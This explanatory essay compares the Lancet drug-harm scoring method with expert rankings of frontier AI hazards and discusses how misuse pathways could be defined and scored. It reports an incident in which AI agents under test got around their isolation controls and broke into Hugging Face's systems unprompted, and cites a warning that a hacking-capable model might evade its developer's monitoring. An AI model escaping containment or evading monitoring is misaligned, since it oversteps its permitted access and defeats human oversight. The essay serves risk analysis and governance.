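# Ranking frontier AI hazards by expert scoring, on the model of the Lancet drug-harm study

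## The Lancet drug-harm study and how it worked

In March 2007 the medical journal *The Lancet* published *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs*, which ranked twenty drugs by the harm they do. Nutt, King and colleagues asked panels of experts to score each drug from 0 to 3 on nine kinds of harm, then averaged the scores into one number per drug. Heroin ranked first, and khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, ranked last. Alcohol and tobacco, both legal, ranked above LSD and ecstasy, which were in Britain's most heavily punished class of drugs.

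Frontier AI presents a similar sorting problem. The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who build or regulate these models have a long list of things that might go wrong and limited time and money to deal with them. Can a panel of experts score that list the way the drug panels scored theirs, and would the resulting ranking deserve any trust?

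Each entry on such a list is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. For the drug panels, the hazards were substances, which a chemist can tell apart. An AI hazard can be a capability, which is something a model is able to do, such as helping to design a pathogen. It can also be a misuse pathway, which is a route to harm defined by who acts, which AI capability they use, what they target and which safeguards they get past. For example, a small group with little training in biology might get around a model's refusals and use its help to make a virus for release in a city. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international consensus of experts who warned that AI progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

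A panel scoring AI hazards could draw on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which brings together the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Someone still has to decide which hazards take priority, and British drug policy had roughly the same unsolved problem before 2007.

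### Drug classes without a stated method

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts controlled drugs into classes A, B and C, which are meant to reflect how harmful the drugs are. A drug's class determines the penalties for possessing, supplying or importing it, and class A carries the most severe. Nutt and colleagues complained that the system had developed unsystematically from somewhat arbitrary beginnings, with little apparent scientific basis.

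A House of Commons committee had asked the Home Office (the interior ministry) to be more open about what went into its decisions. Ministers responded in *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report from the House of Commons* (2006), five months before the Lancet paper appeared. They named two broad criteria, scientific knowledge and "political and public knowledge". The second included social values, historical precedent and cultural preference. Ministers listed the inputs and their sources but gave no rule for combining them, so a reader who knew everything about the medical and social harms of ecstasy still could not have worked out why it was in class A.

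Ministers could defend the classes on the grounds that courts and police need a stable framework and that people readily understand three broad tiers. A ranking by harm alone leaves out these considerations, which the Home Office had to take into account.

The case of methylamphetamine shows that a drug's class could depend on more than how harmful the drug was. In November 2005 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the expert body that advises ministers, recommended leaving it in class B. Council members accepted that it was very harmful. But few people in Britain were using it, and the council explained in its *Response of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* that a move to class A might draw the attention of potential users. In June 2006, after receiving police intelligence of growing use and of production in Britain, the council recommended class A. The drug's harm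 per use (the harm to one user or from one act) had presumably not changed, but its aggregate harm (the total to society, which also depends on how much use there is) looked likely to grow.

### Nine kinds of harm and a four-point scale

Nutt was a psychopharmacologist at the University of Bristol. His co-authors came from the Forensic Science Service, the Police Foundation and the Medical Research Council. Together they divided harm into three groups and each group into three parameters. A parameter, more often called a criterion, is one kind of harm on which every item gets a score.

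| Group | Parameter | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Acute | Immediate effects, such as failing breath after heroin |
| Physical harm | Chronic | Health effects of repeated use, such as psychosis with stimulants |
| Physical harm | Intravenous | Problems that come with injecting |
| Dependence | Intensity of pleasure | The first rush and the longer high |
| Dependence | Psychological dependence | Repeated use out of craving |
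| Dependence | Physical dependence | Tolerance, intense craving and withdrawal symptoms |
| Social harms | Intoxication | Accidents, violence and damage while under the influence |
| Social harms | Other social harms | Damage to families and social life, including crime |
| Social harms | Health-care costs | The burden on hospitals and other services |

Each expert scored each drug on each parameter in whole numbers: 0 for no risk, 1 for some, 2 for moderate and 3 for extreme risk. The experts had to judge each drug in the form people normally take.

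The evidence behind the nine parameters was uneven. For acute harm, toxicologists can compare a drug's lethal dose with its usual dose, and these figures exist for many of the twenty drugs. For dependence, there are population estimates of how many people who try a drug become dependent on it. Social harm is harder to measure. In the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Minutes of Evidence* (2006), Michael Rawlins, then chairman of the ACMD, told members of parliament that advisers generally had a fair idea of a drug's physical harm and the dependence it produces, but that the evidence on social problems was often qualitative. For khat, a colleague had met a group of Somali women and asked about their attitudes to it. A score of 2 may therefore rest on measured doses for acute harm but on conversations for social harm, and averaging the scores hides this difference.

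The averaging itself was as simple as it could be. For each drug,

$$\text{overall harm} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_9}{9}$$

where each $s$ is the panel's mean score on one parameter. The authors also took the mean of the three parameters within each group, which gave separate figures for physical harm, dependence and social harm.

A weight is the number that sets how much a criterion counts in the total. The formula doesn't state any weights, but it implicitly gives each of the nine parameters a weight of one ninth. The intensity of a drug's pleasure therefore counts exactly as much as the chance that a dose will kill. A group's share of the total also depends on how many parameters it has. Dependence makes up a third of the total because it has three of the nine parameters, but it would make up a quarter if it had been split into only two.

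### The two panels

Members of an earlier inquiry into the Misuse of Drugs Act first tried out the scoring procedure. The authors then refined it, wrote guidance notes and gave it to two separate groups.

The authors first sent a questionnaire to the 77 consultant psychiatrists on the Royal College of Psychiatrists' register of addiction specialists. Twenty-nine of them (38 per cent) replied. Each respondent had 14 drugs to rate. The authors included alcohol and tobacco because long and widespread use has made their harms well known, which gives scorers a familiar benchmark. The paper does not show whether the 48 doctors who did not reply would have scored differently.

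The second group had a wider range of expertise, with members from chemistry, pharmacology, forensic science, psychiatry, epidemiology and other medical fields, and from the legal and police services. They scored the psychiatrists' 14 drugs plus six others, and the published ranking is based on their scores.

This group used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score separately, see the group's scores and reasons, and may then revise. The organisers told participants in advance which drugs a meeting would cover and gave them recent review articles. At the meeting, each participant first scored alone. The organisers then showed the whole group the scores for each parameter, and the discussion concentrated on why some scores were outliers, such as a 3 where most people had given a 1. Participants could then change any of their scores, and the final scores were averaged. If an expert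 felt unable to score a drug on some parameter, the missing score was left out of the average rather than counted as zero.

Discussing outlying scores can reveal something only one expert knows, but it can also pressure that expert into giving way. The final mean scores don't show which happened.

Scoring was slow, since rating 20 drugs on nine parameters takes 180 scores per person. The group needed four meetings, with between eight and 16 people scoring at any one time. Every meeting included the full range of expertise, but because attendance varied, not all the drugs were scored by the same people. Anyone planning a similar exercise for AI should probably expect these problems too, as the list of hazards could easily run past 20.

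For the 14 drugs that both groups rated, the authors plotted one group's overall scores against the other's and found them roughly similar. They took this as a sign that the process is robust, though two groups can agree and both be wrong.

### The ranking

The table gives the second panel's results. The paper shows the overall scores only in a bar chart, so the last column is the mean of the three published group means. The classes are those in force when the panel scored the drugs.

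| Drug | Legal class | Physical harm | Dependence | Social harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | A | 2.78 | 3.00 | 2.54 | 2.77 |
| Cocaine | A | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.30 |
| Barbiturates | B | 2.23 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Street methadone | A | 1.86 | 2.08 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Alcohol | none | 1.40 | 1.93 | 2.21 | 1.85 |
| Ketamine | none | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Benzodiazepines | C | 1.63 | 1.83 | 1.65 | 1.70 |
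| Amphetamine | B | 1.81 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| Tobacco | none | 1.24 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| Buprenorphine | C | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Cannabis | C | 0.99 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Solvents | none | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| 4-MTA | A | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| LSD | A | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Methylphenidate | B | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Anabolic steroids | C | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
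| GHB | C | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| Ecstasy | A | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Alkyl nitrites | none | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Khat | none | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Tobacco is a good drug on which to follow the arithmetic. For physical harm the panel gave it 0.9 on acute harm, 2.9 on chronic harm and 0 on intravenous harm, since nobody injects it. The mean of those three is about 1.27. (The published figure is 1.24, and the gap is small enough to come from the rounding of the individual scores to one decimal place.) For dependence it got 2.3 for pleasure, 2.6 for psychological and 1.8 for physical dependence, with a published mean of 2.21. Its social scores were 0.8 for intoxication, 1.1 for other social harms and 2.4 for health-care costs, with a mean of 1.42. Then

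$$\frac{1.24 + 2.21 + 1.42}{3} = 1.62$$

which puts tobacco ninth.

Some drugs ranked similarly in all three groups of harm. According to the paper, heroin, cocaine, barbiturates and street methadone were in the top five in every group, and khat, alkyl nitrites and ecstasy were in the bottom five. Other drugs' ranks differed between groups. Anabolic steroids ranked fairly high for physical harm but near the bottom for dependence, which can't be seen from their overall score of 1.15.

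The result that mattered for policy was the comparison between harm scores and legal classes. Of the eight highest-scoring drugs, three were in class A and two were uncontrolled, and the same was true of the eight lowest. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Between class and harm score it was −0.26, with p = 0.26, which means that if the two were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong about a quarter of the time.

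The classes may still have been related to harm, since a modest relation is hard to tell from chance with only twenty drugs. The average overall score is roughly 1.8 for class A, 1.6 for class B and 1.4 for class C, which matches the legal ranking. The stronger evidence against the classification is the spread within class A, from heroin at 2.77 to ecstasy at 1.09, and the position of alcohol, which was unclassified but scored higher than half of class A. Nutt and colleagues suggested that if Britain wanted to keep three classes, it could put alcohol and everything above it in class A, and cannabis and everything below it in class C. But they found only a hint of a natural gap in the scores, between buprenorphine and cannabis, and regarded sharp dividing lines as essentially arbitrary without one.

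Alcohol's fifth place depends on whether a blank score counts as zero. The published table gives no score for alcohol's intravenous harm, though it gives tobacco and cannabis a 0 each. Alcohol's published mean for physical harm, 1.40, is about what results if the blank counts as zero. If the mean covers only acute and chronic harm, alcohol's physical harm rises to about 2.1 and its overall score to about 2.08, level with barbiturates in third place. Counting the blank as zero is defensible, since people don't inject alcohol, just as they don't inject tobacco. But whoever runs a scoring exercise should decide before seeing the ranking whether a criterion that doesn't apply to an item counts as zero or is left out of the mean.

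### The limits the authors stated

Nutt and colleagues warned that a plain average over nine parameters would not give a valid indication of the harm of a drug like MPTP, a contaminant of some designer drugs. A single dose of MPTP can damage the brain so badly that the user develops an extreme form of Parkinson's disease.

This follows from the formula, in which any one parameter can add at most 3/9, or 0.33, to the overall score. If a substance scored the maximum for both acute and chronic harm but zero for everything else, because nobody enjoyed it, craved it or took it more than once, its overall score would be 6/9, or 0.67. That would rank it below khat.

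Tobacco is a real but milder case of the same problem. Its score of 2.9 for chronic harm is the highest in the table, above heroin's 2.5, and by the paper's figures smoking accounts for 60 per cent of drug-related deaths in Britain. Yet after its chronic score is averaged with a low acute score and a zero for injection, tobacco scores lower for physical harm than methylphenidate, the medicine sold as Ritalin. This effect of averaging seems to matter more for AI than any other limitation of the method the paper lists, because a misuse pathway that leads to an engineered pandemic could well score extremely high on deaths and unremarkably on most other criteria.

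The authors also suspected that their nine parameters overlapped, so that they counted the same harm more than once. Injection is the clearest candidate. It has its own parameter, but the authors also link it to sudden death (acute harm), a faster and stronger rush (pleasure) and the spread of HIV and hepatitis (health-care costs). They thought they had too few scores to estimate how strongly the parameters were correlated. They did run one sensitivity analysis, a check on whether changing weights or scores changes the ranking. When they dropped intravenous harm and health-care costs, the drugs people inject still ranked high.

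That is right, but other drugs change rank. Repeating the calculation from the published table without those two parameters moves tobacco from ninth place to about sixth, and amphetamine from eighth to about ninth. The ranking is therefore fairly stable at the top but not in the middle, where drugs' scores are a few hundredths of a point apart.

There were also doubts about what some of the scores measured. Many people smoke cannabis mixed with tobacco, which may have raised its scores for physical harm and dependence. Users of ecstasy, ketamine and GHB often combine them with each other or with alcohol, which makes it hard to tell which drug did the damage. The panel scored crack and powdered cocaine as one drug, although crack is generally thought more dangerous, and its scores for benzodiazepines may mostly reflect temazepam, the most abused of them. The authors advised scoring such variants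 separately in any formal use of the method. They also cautioned against comparing alcohol and tobacco directly with the other drugs, because legal drugs are easier to get and this could affect their harms. Yet the paper's chart ranks all twenty together, and its conclusions rely on where alcohol and tobacco fall in that ranking.

For the weighting problem, the authors pointed to multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that score options on several criteria, weight the criteria and combine the results. The scoring resembles what the 2007 panels did, but in MCDA somebody has to set the weights deliberately and defend them. In *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, the ACMD acknowledged that science cannot do this alone. Research can show how much crime or how many deaths a drug causes, but not whether the crime matters more than the deaths. That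 depends on who is judging and for what purpose. A group dividing up a budget might reasonably choose different weights from a group drafting a criminal law.

Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) followed the 2007 study with a weighted one, *Drug harms in the UK*, which used multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) to score 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria. Alcohol, which ranked fifth in 2007, came first with 72 points, ahead of heroin with 55.

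## Expert rankings of AI hazards made so far

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2010 drug study, with its deliberately chosen weights, for frontier AI, but several panels have ranked AI hazards by simpler methods. The largest panel, with 272 experts, finished in November 2025 and covered hazards from toxic content to biological weapons. An older, much smaller panel covered only crime.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

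*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how experts from 37 countries rated the harm that each of 24 AI risks might do by late 2030. Researchers at MIT's FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland in Australia ran the study. They used the Delphi method, as the second drug panel had, but online and with anonymous comments, so nobody had to defend an outlying score in front of colleagues.

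Participants needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, they included professors, government policymakers, risk managers from banks and other large companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, with reasons if they wished, and could revise them in October and again in November. Some of the comments they read came with a summary written by AI. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

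The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. Some are hazards in the sense used here, such as the use of AI to develop weapons. Others are closer to background conditions, such as "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Such a race would make many of the other risks worse.

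Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, which covers AI systems whose decisions people can't explain.

The severity scale had five levels, and the organisers defined each level for ten areas of harm. Three of the ten are shown here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
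|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
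| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The money column has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but pilot testers found this too low, because some risks already cost more than that every year. The organisers raised it to $100 billion and judged that adding a sixth level to fill the gap would make the survey harder without making it much more precise.

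The AI experts spread 100 percentage points over the five levels of harm, whereas each drug scorer had to choose one whole number. An expert who expected moderate harm but saw a small chance of disaster could therefore record both. One expert on unfair discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, reasoning that biased systems for hiring, credit and health care were spreading without adequate safeguards.

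From these answers the authors calculated two figures for each risk. The probability of catastrophe is the average number of points that experts put on level 5. The mean severity is the average level, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. The discrimination expert's answer gives a mean severity of 3.3 with no chance of catastrophe, so a fairly high mean doesn't necessarily imply a risk of catastrophe.

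The biggest difference from the drug studies is that experts gave a single distribution of points for all ten areas of harm together. Twenty points on catastrophe might therefore stand for a million deaths, a financial collapse or the end of democracy, and two experts who gave the same answer may have meant different things. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one area over the others, perhaps because financial harm is easier to estimate. In effect, each expert weighted the areas privately, and nobody can now recover those weights.

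### What the Delphi panel found

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | With mitigations |
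|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within this top five means very little, since only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. The intervals for the probability of catastrophe also overlap. These intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the whole group being too worried or too relaxed.

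Ranking the hazards by probability of catastrophe would change the top five. AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against the goals of the people who build or use them, is outside the top five by mean severity, but its probability of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17 per cent. That is well above the figure for false information, which would drop to sixth place or lower. The ranking by probability of catastrophe is probably more useful to someone whose main concern is preventing the worst outcomes.

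Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion can count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. The probabilities can't be added up to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the experts weren't asked about that and the outcomes are probably correlated.

Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that had started high, dropping about ten percentage points to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics and about eight points to 9 per cent for misalignment. No risk fell below 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: three at 12 per cent (dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm) and two at 11 per cent (power centralization; inequality and unemployment).

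The size of each drop may not show how well a risk responds to effort. Saeri and colleagues caution that high-scoring risks had further to fall, and that experts may have counted mitigations already under way. They also described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence, to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, so one expert may have imagined a binding treaty and another a few voluntary audits. The result for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters in the study.

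The organisers also asked all the experts, whatever their field, to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a basic picture of the facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6 per cent. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. The authors suggest that experts may give more weight to risks outside their own field when these are prominent, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

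Experts also rated who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it, which the drug panels had not done. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. These questions are useful for planning a new exercise, but each expert had to rate seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors, which left less time for judging the risks themselves.

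### Limits of the Delphi study

Many of the weaknesses come from having only 24 broad categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf AI tool. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under that heading or under dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues accepted broad categories because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable. But knowing that weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top does little to help a company decide which misuse pathway to block first.

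The levels of harm may not match across areas either. A permanent worldwide dictatorship and the deaths of a million people both count as catastrophic, though the authors suggest the dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They think a proper severity scale would need its own Delphi study.

One of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems that might be sentient, didn't fit the criteria, because all ten areas of harm concern people, institutions or the environment. The organisers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but many found this difficult. The risk got low ratings, as any item will if no criterion covers the harm it does. The study left it out of the main charts and warned readers not to conclude that it is unimportant.

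The paper also notes that its experts specialize in AI risk but have no track record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment. They were not asked which mitigations would work or what they would cost. A catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce calls for a different response from a moderate one with an easy fix, so a ranking by severity is not enough to decide what to do.

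### Earlier rankings of AI crimes and threats

In February 2019 researchers at University College London (UCL) gathered 31 people for two days to rank how criminals and terrorists might use AI over the next 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the police and defence, and seven from companies. The results came out in the journal *Crime Science* in 2020. The group ranked fake audio and video that impersonates real people as the most serious threat, as the university reported in its press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

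Delegates worked in six groups and rated each crime on four dimensions: the harm it would do, the criminal's profit (which could be money, terror or a ruined reputation), how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. For each dimension, each group placed sticky notes on a grid of seven columns, scored from −3 to +3. The two end columns had room for one note each and the middle column for four.

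This technique, called Q-sorting, prevents a group from rating everything as extreme, but the scores are purely relative. One crime has to get +3 for harm even if every crime on the grid is trivial, and the grid can't show whether the worst crime is slightly worse than the next or a thousand times worse.

The researchers averaged the groups' scores, put the four dimensions on a common scale and combined them as follows:

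$$\text{threat} = \min(\text{achievability} + \text{difficulty of stopping},\ \text{harm} + \text{profit})$$

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for its impact. Because the formula takes the lower of the two, a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. Delegates thought tailored phishing (fraudulent messages that AI adapts to each victim) only slightly more harmful than average, but it reached the top six because it was easy, profitable and hard to stop. "Market bombing", the use of AI trading to crash a financial market, scored high for harm and profit but fell in the middle group because it looked very difficult.

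That may be sensible for a police force planning its next few years, but it is more worrying for frontier AI. The pathways that could kill the most people may also be the hardest to carry out, and under this formula their difficulty would obscure how harmful they are. The researchers were unsure how to weight the four dimensions and called the combined result only broadly indicative.

The ranking is now mostly of historical interest. Deepfake fraud did become common, and Saeri and colleagues list it among the harms that people already suffer daily. Other judgements have held up less well. The UCL delegates put AI cyberattacks in the middle group, partly because they doubted that criminals could carry them out, but the 2025 panel scored weapons and cyberattacks level with its top risk. The UCL list doesn't include biological weapons.

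The researchers acknowledged that news also influenced the delegates. During the workshop, a story broke about an AI text generator that its creators considered too dangerous to release, which reinforced the view that AI-written fake news was easy to achieve.

Tsyganok, Holota and colleagues ran a smaller exercise for a workshop in Kyiv in November 2023. Nine experts, from a research institute, the defence ministry, a military academy and a technology company, each listed the AI threats they considered most important, for a combined total of 46. The organisers used an AI tool to group similar entries, and the experts then voted on the wording, which left eight threats. Each expert rated the importance of each threat on a seven-point scale, and the organisers added up the points.

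"Importance" was the only criterion, so the totals don't show what made a threat important. Tsyganok and colleagues chose this method to save time, but they would have preferred pairwise comparison, in which experts judge two threats at a time. They advised against using their method again because one person can outvote a group on a long scale. For example, if four experts give a threat 10 points out of 100 and a fifth gives it 100, it totals 140, more than the 125 for a threat that all five gave 25.

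### Multi-criteria analysis of AI hazards

None of these exercises was a full MCDA, because no panel set weights for separate criteria. A short search found no full MCDA of frontier AI hazards, though one may exist.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses MCDA alongside cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and robust decision making (which tests each option against many possible futures). It calls the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". The paper treats them as ways to choose between courses of action, such as releasing a model, delaying it or restricting access, rather than as ways to rank hazards.

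Ziosi and colleagues come closer to the ranking problem when they discuss how to combine several risks into one judgement. AI developers mostly use their safety frameworks to judge whether each risk is acceptable on its own, and the frameworks often don't cover the total risk. A weighted sum is one established way to combine risks, but Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods work for frontier AI, where the harms range from financial losses to deaths and violations of rights. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. A weighted sum can't guarantee that result, for the same reason that a plain average understates the harm of MPTP.

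Outside frontier AI, researchers have applied multi-criteria methods to the use of AI in particular sectors. *Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education* ranks 24 risks to universities with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), an MCDA method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons of the criteria. A consistency check detects contradictory comparisons, such as rating A above B, B above C and C above A. The weights were 29 per cent for academic integrity, 19 per cent each for data protection and bias, 12 per cent each for misinformation and student disengagement, and 8 per cent for transparency and dependency together.

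These six criteria look more like groups of risks than the kinds of harm that the drug studies weighted. The 29 per cent seems to mean that cheating is the most pressing problem for universities. The six criteria also omit deaths and injuries, so a panel on frontier AI could borrow the technique but not the weights.

Mohamed, Al-Mhdawi and colleagues had 80 construction experts assess the risks of using generative AI in building projects. Their multi-criteria model uses fuzzy logic, which treats a judgement such as "high" as a matter of degree. In *Navigating ethical minefields*, Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025) studied how the ethical risks of generative AI affect one another. They used a technique called grey DEMATEL, which separates the risks that drive others from those that mainly result from them. This technique could help with an item like competitive dynamics, which causes much of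 its harm through other risks.

### How the exercises compare with the 2007 drug study

| | Lancet drug study | UCL crime workshop | Tsyganok and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 drugs | 18 crimes after analysis | 8 threats | 24 risks |
| Criteria | 9 kinds of harm | Harm, profit, achievability, difficulty of stopping | Importance | Severity, across 10 areas of harm |
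| Scale | 0 to 3 | −3 to +3, forced spread | 7 points | 100 points over 5 levels |
| Weights | Equal, by default | No explicit weights; lower of two sums | None | None stated; each expert's own |
| Panel | 8 to 16 per meeting | 31, in six groups | 9 | 272, with 34 to 163 per risk |

The Delphi study has by far the largest panel and is the only one of the four that ties its levels to numbers of deaths and sums of money. It also records how unsure each expert was. The Lancet study is much cruder in these respects, but because it scores each kind of harm separately, a reader can change the weights and recalculate the ranking from the published scores. The UCL ratings allow something similar, though only one of their four dimensions is harm to victims or society. Saeri and colleagues have published all their data, but a reader who cares more about deaths than about democracy can't reweight the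 results, because the experts never scored the two separately.

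## Choosing what to rank and which harms to score

A panel needs a list of hazards distinct enough to score before it can rate each kind of harm separately. That list is harder to draw up for AI than it was for drugs.

### Where one hazard ends and the next begins

AI experts argue about whether one hazard is really a kind of another, which the 2007 panel never had to do with drugs such as heroin and ketamine. Saeri and colleagues needed a footnote to separate "weapons and cyberattacks" from "dangerous capabilities". A harm belongs in the first category if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could also come about by accident or because a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

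An incident in July 2026 shows how awkward this rule is to apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls isolating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. Most people would call it a cyberattack, but no person was using AI as a weapon, so under the footnote's rule it seems to count as a dangerous capability. It could also count as misalignment, another of the 24 risks. Three experts could therefore raise their scores for three different risks because of the same incident.

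One AI capability can also make the hazards from others worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require, warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work for a long time without direction might evade the company's monitoring. The company would then have less control over every other risk. Including this effect in the score for hacking would partly count the other hazards twice, but leaving it out would omit one of the main reasons to worry about hacking. A reasonable compromise is to score only the direct harm and record separately which other hazards the capability makes worse.

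The boundaries between drugs can also be unclear. The 2007 panel scored crack and powdered cocaine as one drug, which came second. When Nutt and colleagues scored them separately in 2010, crack came third with 54 points and powdered cocaine fifth with 27, a twofold difference that the combined score had hidden. It makes sense to split an item when its variants differ this much in harm.

Two items can deserve separate scores and still need a joint decision, as Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson pointed out in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011). A government that banned every drug above some score between 27 and 54 would ban crack and allow powdered cocaine. But crack would still be widely available, because it is easy to make from powdered cocaine.

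Splitting an item can also distort a ranking. If a panel scores the total harm from each item, cyber intrusion (breaking into computer systems without permission) might come first as a single item. If the panel split it into ten kinds of break-in, perhaps none of them would rank in the top ten. The items therefore need to be about equally broad.

### Models, capabilities or pathways

A panel could rank AI models, their capabilities or the ways people misuse them, and cyber intrusion looks quite different in each case.

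A model is the closest thing in AI to a drug, because it has a name and a maker who can withdraw it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A ranking of models would help a regulator decide which to inspect first. But developers replace their models often, so the ranking would go out of date quickly. A single score for Astra would also combine its abilities in hacking, biology and everything else.

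Capabilities last longer than models, and testers can measure a capability such as "finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human guidance" in any developer's model. But the capability alone doesn't determine the harm. As OpenAI points out, AI that helps attackers exploit flaws and steal passwords also helps defenders find and repair those flaws. To score this capability, an expert must first imagine who is using it, and different experts will imagine different users.

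With a pathway, the organisers settle these details in advance. An expert can then estimate what happens if a criminal group uses a model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. A pathway also shows where someone could intervene, whether by improving the model's refusals, the checks on new accounts or the hospital's backups. But there are endless possible pathways, so a list of 30 will miss some that matter. Pathways also suit deliberate misuse better than slow harms with no attacker, such as a decline in people's skills.

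For misuse, pathways seem the best unit to score, grouped by the capability they depend on so that a developer can see which capability the worst ones need. The actor in a pathway doesn't have to be a person, and a list limited to pathways that start with a criminal or a hostile state would have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the description of a pathway needs

The definition of a misuse pathway already includes the actor, the capability, the target and the safeguards. For scoring, the description should also state a baseline and a time period.

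| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group with basic hacking skills |
| Capability | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws |
| Target | The computer network of a regional hospital group |
| Safeguards | The model refuses obvious requests for attacks, and the hospitals keep ordinary backups |
| Baseline | What the group could do with the tools available in 2021 |
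| Period | The next three years |

The actor matters because the same help is much more useful to some people than to others. OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons therefore specify who is being helped. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help in making a known threat to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It can reach the higher "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The cybersecurity thresholds mostly describe what the model can do and don't name an attacker, so a panel that borrowed them would have to add one.

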